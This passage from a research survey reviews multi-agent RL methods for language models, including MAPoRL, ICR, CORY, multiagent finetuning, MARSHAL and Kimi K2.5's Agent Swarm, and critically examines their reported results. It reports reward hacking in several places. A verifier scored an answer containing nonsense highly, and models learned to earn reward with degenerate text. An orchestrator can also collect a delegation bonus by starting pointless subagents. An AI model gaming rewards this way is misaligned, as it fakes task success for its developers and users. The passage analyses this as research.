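They did train mixed pairs, combining Phi-3 with either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3-8B, and both pairs did better after training. In one example problem, a flag has 76 stars in three rows of 8, two rows of 6 and an unknown number of rows of 5. Phi-3 first miscounted the rows, while Qwen set up the right equation but then added rows of 7 that did not exist. The trained pair corrected these mistakes and reached the right answer of eight rows of 5, while the untrained pair kept the extra rows of 7.

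The same example shows a problem that accuracy doesn't measure. The verifier gave Qwen's correct answer 0.903 even though it included the phrase "Reward reasoning validates as concise completion computation completion", and gave Phi-3's clear and correct solution only 0.224. Park and colleagues had already added penalties for very short answers, repeated words and stray text after the final answer, because the models had learned to earn reward with them. On ANLI they also needed a check for meaningless text. A model that picks up these habits could become worse at ordinary writing even if its solo scores on mathematics stay the same.

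### Knowing when to accept a suggestion

A good partner should accept useful suggestions and reject bad ones. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) illustrates this with a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the rule to test is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing it requires turning over U and 9. If someone suggests turning over 8, a good partner should decline, because nothing on the other side of that card could break the rule.

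Nath and Krishnaswamy argue that standard RL and preference training treat a suggestion as just more context, without teaching the model to judge whether it will help. Their method, ICR (interruptible collaborative roleplayer), adds a second KL penalty to the usual one:

objective = task reward − λ_H · KL(model ‖ reference model) − λ_I · KL(model ‖ same model with a warning)

The warning is a few sentences in the prompt saying that the partner's suggestion will not improve the result. Suppose the model chooses card 8 with probability 0.8 after the suggestion, but only 0.2 when the prompt also contains the warning. The second KL term is then 0.83. If the warning doesn't change the model's probabilities, the term is zero.

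A model can avoid this penalty without good judgement, by always ignoring suggestions or by always following them despite the warning, so the task reward has to rule out both. In training on the card task, a penalty strength of λ_I = 0.2 worked best. At 0.01 the penalty was too weak, and at 1.0 training favoured consistency over solving the task.

Nath and Krishnaswamy trained Llama-3-8B models for the card task and a task in which a group uses a balance scale to work out the weights of blocks. In the main tests, GPT-4o made the suggestions over 15 turns. The score on the block task combines the number of shared conclusions, out of a possible 37, with their correctness.

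| Training and partner | Blocks | Cards (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 5.97 | 0.71 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 0.81 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 0.82 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 0.88 |
| ICR with a weaker partner | 8.45 | 0.80 |
| ICR with suggestions hidden | 7.23 | 0.75 |

Hiding the suggestions roughly halved ICR's block score, so the model was still using its partner's input. The penalty itself also seems to matter, since ordinary PPO with the warning in half of its training prompts scored only 8.34 on the blocks.

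But the evidence that ICR resists bad advice is much weaker. ICR lost most of its advantage when an untrained Llama-3-8B replaced GPT-4o as the partner. That partner was less capable but not deliberately misleading, and Nath and Krishnaswamy leave tests with misleading partners to future work. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) includes such partners in training. In its GSM8K debates, one agent learns to mislead the other, which slightly lowers accuracy during training compared with a cooperative partner. A developer might accept this lower accuracy if the agents will later work with unfamiliar, unreliable partners.

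### CORY: a partner only for training

*Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents CORY, a method that uses two copies of one model to produce a better model that works alone. The first copy, the pioneer, answers the question. The second, the observer, reads the question and the pioneer's answer, then writes its own. Each copy receives the sum of the two answers' rewards, minus a KL penalty on its own output. The copies swap roles every five updates so that neither comes to depend on seeing another answer first.

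CORY is meant to give a better trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K with four strengths of the KL penalty. Over this range, CORY gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than single-model PPO.

The observer's position helps explain this, because the observer can earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time alone, but 60% of the time after reading a useful answer. Counting only success and failure, raising its success rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of about 1.15 when it answers alone, but only 0.23 when it reads the answer first. Swapping roles is meant to carry that advantage over to answering alone. In an experiment without swaps, both copies still earned good rewards, but their KL rose well above CORY's, and the pioneer's rose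 more than the observer's.

Ma and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. PPO and CORY reached similar rewards, but PPO's KL was more than twice as high. PPO's continuations show what Ma and colleagues call distribution collapse, in which a model over-optimises the reward and its output becomes extremely biased. One consisted almost entirely of words such as "marvelous", "splendid" and "magnificent". CORY's continuations were still clumsy, but more varied. A single GPT-2 model of twice the size did not solve the problem, so CORY's advantage is unlikely to come from having more weights in total.

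CORY remained stable at both learning rates tested, while PPO collapsed at the higher one. On GSM8K, a collapsed PPO model kept generating new questions until it ran out of space. The difference in stability is good evidence that CORY is easier to train, but stable training does not guarantee good results. The best CORY model solved only about 18% of the GSM8K test questions on the first attempt. In one published example, the question is about the cost of nuts and dried fruit, but the answer attributed to CORY is a count of someone's notebooks. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at the lower learning rate, CORY's KL stayed low but its reward did not improve, while PPO's reward rose steadily.

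### Multiagent finetuning: different data for each copy

CORY's two copies end up performing almost identically. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) wanted the copies to differ, because a vote among near-identical models adds little. They made six copies of one model, three to generate answers and three to act as critics. The generators answer first, the critics revise after reading a summary of the other answers, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

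The vote also supplies the training labels, so the method needs no answer key. Each generator trains with SFT only on its own first answers that match the final vote. Each critic trains on its own successful discussions, with a chosen proportion of cases where it corrected an early mistake and cases where it kept a right answer. Small differences between the copies can grow because no copy trains on another's text.

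The table shows accuracy on 500 of the easier competition problems in MATH after one round of training. Each score has a standard error of about two points.

| Model | Working alone | Untrained debate | One trained model debating with itself | Multiagent finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
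| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

For three of the four models, more than half of the improvement over working alone existed before training for the debate or came from training a single model. Using separate data added 2.0 to 5.0 points, a modest gain given that the full method has to store and run six sets of weights.

The advantage grew with further rounds. After five rounds, Phi-3 had risen from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%. Training a single model stopped helping after one round and then made it worse, as its answers became more alike. The separately trained copies stayed diverse by several measures. Making a single model's answers more random didn't work as well, which suggests that randomness alone doesn't produce enough useful variety.

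*MADA-RL* (2026) later used RL with the same split between generators and critics. It does not claim that the agents argue explicitly or persuade one another. The same caution applies to all these systems, because a critic can raise accuracy by picking the most common of three answers without understanding any of them.

Subramaniam and colleagues also trained Mistral copies on MATH and tested them on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The trained copies scored 53.0%, compared with 42.1% for the model alone and 49.7% for a debate between untrained copies. Training therefore added only 3.3 of the 10.9 points gained over the model alone, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Copies trained on simple arithmetic such as a + b·c + d − e·f did just as well, with 53.3%, so mathematical knowledge learned from MATH probably doesn't explain the transfer. The copies may have become better at debating,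 or just more reliable at working through a calculation and stating the result.

### What low KL and transfer say about other abilities

Ma and colleagues present CORY's low KL divergence from the starting model as a success, whereas Subramaniam and colleagues report that KL from the base model rose with each round of multiagent finetuning and take this as a sign of healthy specialisation. Both views make sense for the task the models were trained on, but neither project measured the effect on general abilities.

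Given Shenfeld and colleagues' findings, a model trained with CORY has probably forgotten less than a PPO model with the same reward and twice the KL. This predicts only which model forgot less, and isn't evidence that either kept its knowledge. Like TeamTR's limit, CORY's KL covers only the practised tasks, here film reviews and school mathematics. A high KL doesn't prove damage either, since a model has to change to learn something new.

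The benefit transfers to another reasoning test, so it is not confined to one dataset. But GSM8K, MATH and ANLI all require some reasoning followed by a short answer that a program can check. High scores on them are weak evidence that a model can still follow a word limit, recall facts or refuse to help with a crime. Transfer from games to mathematics would be similarly weak evidence. Subramaniam and colleagues did use MMLU, where their Llama 3 team scored 68.8%, compared with 65.8% for a debate without training. But they had trained that team on 500 other MMLU questions, so the result measures how much the team learned rather than whether it lost other abilities.

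A team's score can rise even when every member gets worse. Suppose three copies of a model each answer 70% of questions correctly, and always the same ones. Their majority vote is then also right 70% of the time. If training lowers each copy's accuracy to 66% but makes their errors independent, the majority vote is right 73% of the time.

Subramaniam and colleagues' mathematical illustration of specialisation works in a similar way. Each copy has a fixed total of skill divided among three topics, so when training improves it at its best topic, it gets worse at the other two. For example, a copy that starts with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29 after one round. Real models need not have this limit, but testing each of the six copies alone on topics it rarely got right in training would show whether their diversity comes with a similar loss of skill.

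## Training through games: MARSHAL

MAPoRL's verifier gave a high score to an answer containing nonsense, and GPT-4 overrated the conversations in *SOTOPIA-π*. Games avoid such scoring errors because their rules determine who won. In self-play, one model plays every role, so it gets unlimited practice with an opponent or partner that improves along with it, and nobody has to write questions or label answers. Researchers hope that habits such as working out what a partner knows will carry over to teams doing ordinary work.

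Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. They trained a specialist on each of three two-player games and a generalist on all three:

- Tic-tac-toe, in which both players see the whole board.
- Kuhn poker, in which each player puts in one chip, receives one of three cards, and then bets another chip or passes.
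- Mini Hanabi, a cooperative game. Players see their partner's three cards but not their own, and spend shared tokens on hints about colour or rank. Both get a point for each card either of them plays in the right order, up to four.

The reward also favoured short responses and correct formatting. An invalid move ended the game and brought a 10-point penalty. Training lasted 200 updates, each using 128 trajectories per game.

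### Credit by turn

Plain GRPO gives every turn of a game the same advantage. MARSHAL adds up the rewards from each turn onwards and then subtracts the average of these sums:

A_k = R_k − mean(R), where R_k = r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_K

A Hanabi player might get rewards of 0, 1 and 1 over three turns in one game, and 1, 0 and 0 in another. Adding up the rewards from each turn to the end of the game gives 2, 2 and 1 for the first game and 1, 0 and 0 for the second. Subtracting the mean of these six sums, which is 1, gives credits of +1, +1 and 0 for the first game and 0, −1 and −1 for the second. If the credits were based on the whole-game totals of 2 and 1 instead, every turn in the first game would get +0.5 and every turn in the second would get −0.5, including the one that scored.

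MARSHAL's version credits an opening hint that earns nothing itself but leads to later points. It also undervalues late moves, because less remains to be won. For example, the last turn of the first game scored a point but gets no credit. Comparing each turn only with the average for the same turn in other games would fix this, but few games reach the later turns, so those averages would be unreliable. Yuan and colleagues tested such a method, MT-GRPO, on tic-tac-toe, and the resulting model scored about one point lower in the team tests described below.

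### Credit by role

Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win by the first player is weaker evidence of good play than a win by the second. Suppose the first player's rewards in four games are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the second player's are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean of all eight rewards is 0.5, but the first player's mean is 0.75 and the second player's is 0.25.

| Result | Credit using the pooled mean | Credit using the role's mean |
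|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| First player loses | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Second player wins | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Second player loses | −0.50 | −0.25 |

With the pooled mean, the first player's moves get an average credit of +0.25 and the second player's −0.25, just because of who moves first. With a separate mean for each player, both averages are zero, and a win gets little credit if it was expected and a lot if it was an upset.

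Subtracting separate means doesn't change what training favours in the long run. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the player's own actions leaves the average update the same and affects only the noise in the updates. Here the average squared credit falls from 0.25 to about 0.19.

Reducing noise can determine whether training works at all. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on three competitive games (tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game). They kept a running average reward for each role in each game and subtracted it from new rewards. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its accuracy on mathematics, which the games did not directly test, fell from 35% to 12%.

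### Separate baselines in cooperative teams

The two players in a game act about equally often, but members of a working team may not. For such teams, Feng and colleagues stabilised GRPO with *Dr. MAS*, described earlier, which normalises using a separate mean and standard deviation for each agent, whereas MARSHAL and SPIRAL only subtract a mean.

Their mathematics team has a solver and a verifier, which either accepts the solution or has the solver try again. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

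| Model | Team's weights | Single agent, GRPO | Team, plain GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |

The reported 5.6% gain is relative to plain GRPO's score and amounts to 3.2 points. The 15.2% gain on search is also relative, and about three-quarters of it comes from one setup in which the team learned to stop calling its search agent when trained with plain GRPO. In that setup, accuracy was 28.0% when the agents shared a mean and standard deviation, 39.1% with only the means separate, 42.9% with only the standard deviations separate, and 43.8% with both separate. The agents' rewards therefore evidently differed more in spread than in average level.

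The mathematics teams beat the single agent by 3.1 to 5.7 points, but they could also check and retry their work. Feng and colleagues don't report how well the trained solver does alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from better teamwork, better mathematics or extra attempts.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

Yuan and colleagues tested their models on the training games and on a harder, related game for each: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em (a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds) and Simple Hanabi. In the competitive games, the models played 1,000 games against strong computer players. In Hanabi, each model partnered with itself.

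The table shows the raw scores converted to the paper's scale and averaged over both seats. On this scale, 0 is the worst result any tested model got, and 100 is the theoretical best.

| Game | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 44 | 46 | 53 |
| Kuhn poker | 33 | 0 | 40 |
| Mini Hanabi | 30 | 37 | 54 |
| Connect Four (new) | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Leduc Hold'em (new) | 38 | 26 | 55 |
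| Simple Hanabi (new) | 14 | 14 | 37 |

The generalist improved on every game, including the three it had never played. The paper's headline gain of 28.7% on unfamiliar games appears to be the generalist's lead over SPIRAL on Leduc Hold'em. Its gain over the original Qwen3-4B on that game is about 16 points. Its biggest gain over the original model on a new game is in Simple Hanabi, where the average score rose from 0.8 to 2.2 out of 6.

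Hanabi is the best test of cooperation here, but a model partnered with itself can rely on a private convention, such as a colour hint meaning "play this card now". Yuan and colleagues report no tests that pair a MARSHAL model with a different language model.

### Inside a debate and AutoGen

The more important test used questions from outside games, and the models received no further training for it. Yuan and colleagues put the models into two existing team systems. In MAD (multi-agent debate), one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it and a judge decides. In AutoGen, a framework for cooperating agents, an assistant exchanges messages with an agent that stands in for the user. The table gives average scores on seven tests, five in mathematics and two mostly in science.

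| Model | Alone | MAD | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi specialist | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| Generalist | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

The generalist gained 3.5 points in MAD and 3.0 in AutoGen. An 8-billion-parameter version gained 2.6 and 3.9, so the improvement is less likely to be due to chance.

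The individual gains that Yuan and colleagues emphasise are less certain. The ten-point gain on the AIME in AutoGen is three more correct answers out of 30. Those three answers and two more out of 40 on another competition, the AMC, account for about 70% of the generalist's average gain in AutoGen. The largest gain in MAD, 7.6 points on the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, is 15 questions out of 198.

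Yuan and colleagues also argue that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for AutoGen. The debate results fit this claim, but in AutoGen the poker specialist did exactly as well as the Hanabi specialist.

### Games or training method

MARSHAL differs from SPIRAL in its games and in how it assigns credit, so Yuan and colleagues changed one at a time. Using SPIRAL's credit method on MARSHAL's games lowered the generalist's average from 75.96 to 74.23 in MAD and from 82.15 to 80.39 in AutoGen. It also reduced the Mini Hanabi score to 25, below the untrained model's score.

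Trained with MARSHAL's method but without Hanabi, the model scored 75.24 in MAD and 80.34 in AutoGen. Yuan and colleagues conclude that cooperative games are necessary for cooperative work. However, about 70% of the drop in AutoGen comes from three competition questions. Oddly, this model, which trained on tic-tac-toe and poker, scored 24 in Mini Hanabi, whereas the specialists trained on only one of those games scored 50 and 45. If competitive games simply failed to teach cooperation, those specialists should have done badly too. Differences between training runs may be as large as some of the effects, and repeating the runs with new random seeds would test this.

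The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, gave mixed results on games. Without separate means for each role, the tic-tac-toe specialist did better at its own game, but the poker specialist's Leduc Hold'em score fell from 63 to 29. Without credit by turn, the tic-tac-toe specialist's Simple Hanabi score fell from 30 to 19. Tic-tac-toe gives its game reward only at the end, so every turn has the same game reward still to come. During this specialist's training, credit by turn could therefore distinguish between turns only through the small rewards for format and length.

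The paper's appendix seems to swap the two systems' labels in the team results for these ablations, since the scores labelled MAD closely match the usual AutoGen scores and vice versa. If so, removing either part lowered every specialist's average in both systems, by 0.1 to 2.6 points.

### Better collaboration or better reasoning

The solo scores suggest that both improved, but they can't show how much each contributed. The generalist gained 2.1 points alone, less than it gained in either system. SPIRAL gained 3.0 points alone but only about 1 in each system. If general reasoning explained all the gains, the better solo model should also have been the better team member.

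Removing the separate means for each role had a similar effect. Assuming the labels are swapped, it raised the specialists' solo averages by 0.4 to 2.4 points but lowered their team averages. This is probably the paper's best evidence that some of the training helps specifically with teamwork.

Yuan and colleagues also classified the failures in debates on GPQA-Diamond. Coordination failures, such as ignoring another agent's message or drifting off the task, fell by 11.5%, while formatting errors, repetition and similar failures fell by about 7%. In one AutoGen example, the Hanabi specialist treated the missing closing keyword in its partner's answer as a possible sign of uncertainty, much as a Hanabi player reads a hint. In a debate, the tic-tac-toe specialist identified its role as the opposing side and looked for a different answer, which fits the role but won't help if the first answer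 was right.

The solo scores have a serious weakness, though, because Yuan and colleagues used different evaluation programs for the solo and team tests. The original Qwen3-4B scored 39.8% alone on AQUA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, but 80.7% in MAD. On the science and technology part of MMLU, it scored 57.1% alone and 87.4% in MAD. Debate is unlikely to help that much, so the solo program probably marked many correct answers wrong. AQUA accounts for 1.7 points of the generalist's 2.1-point solo gain, so much of that gain may come from answers the program could read more easily. Using the team tests' program for the solo tests as well would remove this problem.

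Results from other projects suggest that games are only one way to get the solo gains. SPIRAL raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5. The gain was only 2.0 points for an instruction-trained Llama model and 1.4 for a model already trained to reason. So, as with the tool-use training of Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary fine-tuning may also produce much of the larger gain.

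*GameSmith* tested this more directly by training Qwen3-4B-Base on the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter model. Records of games raised its average on 13 solo tests from 45.5 to 62.5, but the same amount of reasoning data without games raised it to 60.8. Further self-play on the games brought the average to 64.9.

A reward for winning also doesn't distinguish between reasoning that transfers and tricks that work only in one game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, contrast learning that a king beats a queen with learning to list the cases and calculate the expected value of each. When they reran SPIRAL with its official code, it scored 45% on the AMC, two questions fewer than the untrained model's 50%. The *SPIRAL* paper reports a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test, averaged over 32 attempts. A single attempt at 40 questions is too unreliable for the rerun to refute that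 result.

Yuan and colleagues argue that self-play is essential, because models trained against a fixed opponent did worse on unfamiliar games. But the tic-tac-toe specialist trained against a fixed opponent had the highest average on solo reasoning tests of any model in the paper, 65.9. Evidently, skill at new games and solo reasoning don't always improve together.

### Which general abilities were tested

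The MARSHAL paper tests mathematics and science, but not instruction following, coding, knowledge of history or law, or refusals of harmful requests. Its count of formatting failures in debates can't replace IFEval, because it covers only one test in one team system. *SPIRAL* tests mathematics, science and broad knowledge, but not instruction following. Another self-play project, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), does use IFEval.

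MARSHAL's solo results include one possible loss. The generalist scored 34.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 39.4% for the original model. Of the 13 game-trained models in the paper, including SPIRAL and the ablations, 12 scored below the original and one equalled it. These comparisons are not independent evidence of a decline, because all 13 use the same score for the original model, and that score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If that score was high by chance, every trained model would look worse by comparison.

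MARSHAL's KL penalty may have limited forgetting but, like TeamTR's limit, it covers only the situations that arise in training, here three games.

The seven solo tests can miss serious failures. The poker specialist trained against a fixed opponent averaged 59.9 on them, less than a point below the original model, but it lost every game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and scored zero in both versions of Hanabi. Even a poor player would occasionally draw a game or play a correct card, so the model was most likely giving invalid moves, perhaps poker moves, despite clear instructions in the prompt.

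## Training a model to direct subagents: Kimi K2.5

Most of the teams described so far consist of small research models. Kimi K2.5 is a general model with about a trillion parameters, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026 for chat, coding and research. It can also act as an orchestrator, in a mode called Agent Swarm. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains how Moonshot trained this skill. In a survey of team training, Zhang considers the model the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents at once, but as of May 2026 neither company had disclosed whether it trains its models to coordinate agents.

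### Parallel-agent RL

The orchestrator has the tools a single agent would have (web search, a browser and a code interpreter). It also has a tool that creates a subagent with a name and a written description of its role, and another that sends a subagent a task. The subagent works on the task separately and returns a single message.

Moonshot calls the training method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. It works as follows:

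1. The developers save a copy of the model partway through its training. This copy plays all the subagents, and its weights stay fixed.
2. The orchestrator attempts each task several times. It can do the work itself or delegate some of it, and it can start many subagents at once.
3. The subagents' messages enter the orchestrator's context as observations, just as search results do.
4. The program scores each attempt and subtracts the average score of all attempts at the same task. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
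5. The update changes the probabilities of the orchestrator's own tokens only. The subagents' text and tool calls play no part in it.

Moonshot starts with small subagent models to save compute and switches to larger ones later. The training tasks are too big for one agent to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some require searching many independent sources, while others involve long documents or downloading many files. The prompts don't include instructions to delegate, so the model has to learn that delegating helps.

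### What fixed subagents solve and what they cost

Suppose an orchestrator sends two subagents to collect hospital prices, and one misreads a page, making the final table wrong. Training with a team reward would penalise the careful subagent as much as the careless one. PARL penalises neither subagent, and treats the misread price as a fault in the orchestrator's environment, like an unreliable website. The orchestrator can learn to have important figures checked.

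This determines which agent to train, but not which of that agent's decisions contributed to the reward. As in plain GRPO, training still rewards useless assignments when a run succeeds.

Fixed subagents also avoid the problem that TeamTR was designed to solve, in which an agent learns from teammates that have since changed. The problem still arises when larger subagents replace small ones. An orchestrator trained with weak subagents may split tasks too finely for strong ones, and it needs further training to adjust.

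The main drawback is that the subagents never learn from the team's results. If they tend to leave out the source of a price, the orchestrator has to request it in every assignment. The orchestrator can't make up for weaknesses that better instructions don't fix, such as poor judgement about which websites to trust. It may also adapt to the habits of one particular subagent model and do worse with others.

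*Kimi K2.5* says that keeping the subagents fixed makes training more stable, which is plausible given the difficulties of joint training. But the paper includes no run in which the subagents also learned, so it doesn't show how much keeping them fixed improved stability or reduced performance.

### The reward and how a model can exploit it

The reward for each attempt has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

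Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards starting subagents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses. Moonshot does not publish their values.

The first bonus is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator stops delegating. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time alone, 30% when it delegates clumsily, and would succeed 60% of the time if it delegated well. Working alone earns more reward at first, so RL trains the model to delegate less and less. Because the model learns only from its own attempts, it never gets the practice it needs to reach 60%. A bonus of 0.15 for delegating raises the average reward for clumsy delegation to 0.45, above the 0.40 for working alone, so the model keeps delegating.

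That bonus allows reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The orchestrator can collect the 0.15 by starting subagents with pointless jobs. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism", and r_finish is meant to discourage it by rewarding completed subtasks. But r_finish can't rule out spurious parallelism, because a subtask such as "reply with the word done" is easy to complete.

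For this reason λ₁ and λ₂ must eventually fall to zero. Suppose four attempts at a hard task all fail, and two of them used subagents. With the 0.15 bonus, the rewards are 0.15, 0.15, 0 and 0, so the delegated attempts get an advantage of +0.075 and the others −0.075. Training then encourages delegation even though it didn't solve the task. This is useful early on, when the model needs to explore, but later it would teach the model to delegate even when that doesn't help. Once both weights are zero, the four failures produce no reward signal, and training rewards the model only for better results.

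During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose smoothly, as Moonshot had hoped. But training initially rewarded parallel work directly, so the increase in parallel work isn't evidence that it helped. *Kimi K2.5* reports no runs that removed one of the bonuses or held the bonus weights constant.

### Critical steps

Moonshot limits each attempt by its critical steps, which approximate how long a user would have to wait. An attempt consists of stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually in one step, and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

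critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three parallel jobs of 10 steps each, the plan has 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. If the jobs take 28, 1 and 1 steps, it has 1 + 28 = 29. Both plans use 31 steps in total, but the uneven one is barely faster than a single agent doing all 30 steps of work.

With a limit of 20 critical steps, only the even split would finish. Training therefore still favors delegation after the bonuses end, because the orchestrator can't complete large tasks within the limit without it.

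The measure ignores the total amount of work. If the orchestrator started seven more subagents to repeat the same 10-step jobs, the total would rise from 31 steps to 101, but the critical steps would stay at 11. Repetition may well improve the answer, as it does in best-of-N, so the training can reward extra attempts as readily as a clever division of labour. Users pay for the extra work, since swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks, according to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm*.

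### Search results and the single-agent comparison

Moonshot tested the swarm on three benchmarks. In BrowseComp, the agent has to find facts that take long research to find. In WideSearch, it has to fill in a large table from the web. Moonshot's own benchmark covers open-ended search, mass downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing more than 100,000 words.

WideSearch uses item-level F1, which combines the share of the agent's entries that are right with the share of the correct entries that the agent found. If the correct table has 100 entries and the agent fills in 80, 72 of them correctly, the two shares are 90% and 72%, and F1 is 80%.

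| Test | Single agent | Single agent that clears its history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, item-level F1 | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

Moonshot reports that the swarm raised the WideSearch score from 72.8% (72.7% in the tables) to 79.0% and cut latency by up to 4.5 times. Latency here means the time needed to reach a given F1, rather than the time to finish a typical task. The swarm was three times as fast as a single agent at a target of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at 70%. Between those targets, the swarm's time grew from 0.6 to 1.6 on a relative scale, though Moonshot describes it as nearly constant. The single agent's time grew from 1.8 to just over 7.

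The single agent was the same finished model with the same basic tools and a context window of 256,000 tokens. In the main comparison, any task that overfilled this window counted as a failure. The swarm rarely overfills a window, because each subagent has its own and sends back only its conclusions.

A much simpler remedy is to delete the single agent's history when its context window fills up and let it continue. This raised its BrowseComp score to 74.9 and cut the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. If Moonshot used all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, that lead is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The swarm also needed substantially fewer critical steps than this version of the single agent. On WideSearch, the single agent ran without this remedy, so part of the swarm's 6.3-point gain may also come from its extra context windows.

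The swarm and the single agent didn't have equal budgets either. On BrowseComp the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, so a swarm with ten subagents could take up to 1,015. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't report the single agent's step limit or the total steps or tokens that each side used. In the system prompts, the swarm was also told to plan efficiently, while the single agent was told that the problem was very difficult. An equal-budget comparison, such as the one in *s³* (2026), would help separate the value of cooperation from that of extra work.

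Moonshot's help page gives very different BrowseComp results, a rise from 15.9% to 33.3% with about 40% fewer critical steps. The page doesn't specify the model or settings used.

In one showcase, a user asks for a web page about 24 hours of video-game footage. The orchestrator starts 32 subagents, one for each video, and later starts nine more to cut clips. The example shows that the swarm can carry out a big job, but it doesn't show that the swarm has learned when to delegate, because the orchestrator's written reasoning refers to an instruction file that says to use subagents for large videos.

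### Does any test isolate swarm training?

None of these tests measures what swarm training added, because both sides of every comparison use the finished model. They show only what the swarm adds when the model runs. To measure the effect of training, Moonshot would have to take a copy of the model from before swarm training, give it the same two delegation tools, and test both copies alone and as orchestrators. If the earlier copy already scored 76 on BrowseComp as an orchestrator, swarm training would account for only 2.4 points. Swarm training may also have made the model worse at working alone, which would explain part of the gap between the single agent and the swarm. The training curve comes closest to isolating the effect, but it covers only training tasks.

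An outside test gives some reason for doubt. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had ten models direct subagents on 400 problems across eight kinds of task. All ten used the same software and chose their subagents from the same pool of models. K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model, but its average score of 32.8 was the second lowest. GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5.

K2.5 did badly even on tasks that resembled its training. It scored 12.1 on wide search, where eight of the other nine models scored between 19 and 39, and it came eighth in downloading files. But it came second in finding the causes of computer failures and in a treasure hunt. It ran many subagents at once, though this saved less time than might be expected. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running only a moderate number at once.

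These results fit the worry that a model can learn to start subagents without learning to use them well, or can depend on the subagents it trained with. But unlike Moonshot's setup, *SwarmBench* also bars the orchestrator from using tools or answering directly, hides part of the task from it, and makes it choose a model for each subagent. It also doesn't test a version of K2.5 without swarm training. So it shows that K2.5's skill transferred poorly to this system, but it doesn't show why.

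### Training both roles in the same weights

Instead of keeping the subagents fixed, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained both roles together in *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, using SFT on Qwen3.6-27B. For each research task, the model proposes team instructions, runs them and judges the results itself to find good ones. It then runs the best instructions 18 times and ranks the results. The top 15 runs become training data, with the team instructions removed from the orchestrator's prompt so the model learns to organise a team without being told to.

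Lee and colleagues trained one adapter on both the orchestrator's and the subagents' conversations. The subagents produced about seven times as many training segments as the orchestrator, so the team sampled the data to give the orchestrator a third of the training. The data came from only 119 runs of eight tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics. They then repeated the process with the trained model.

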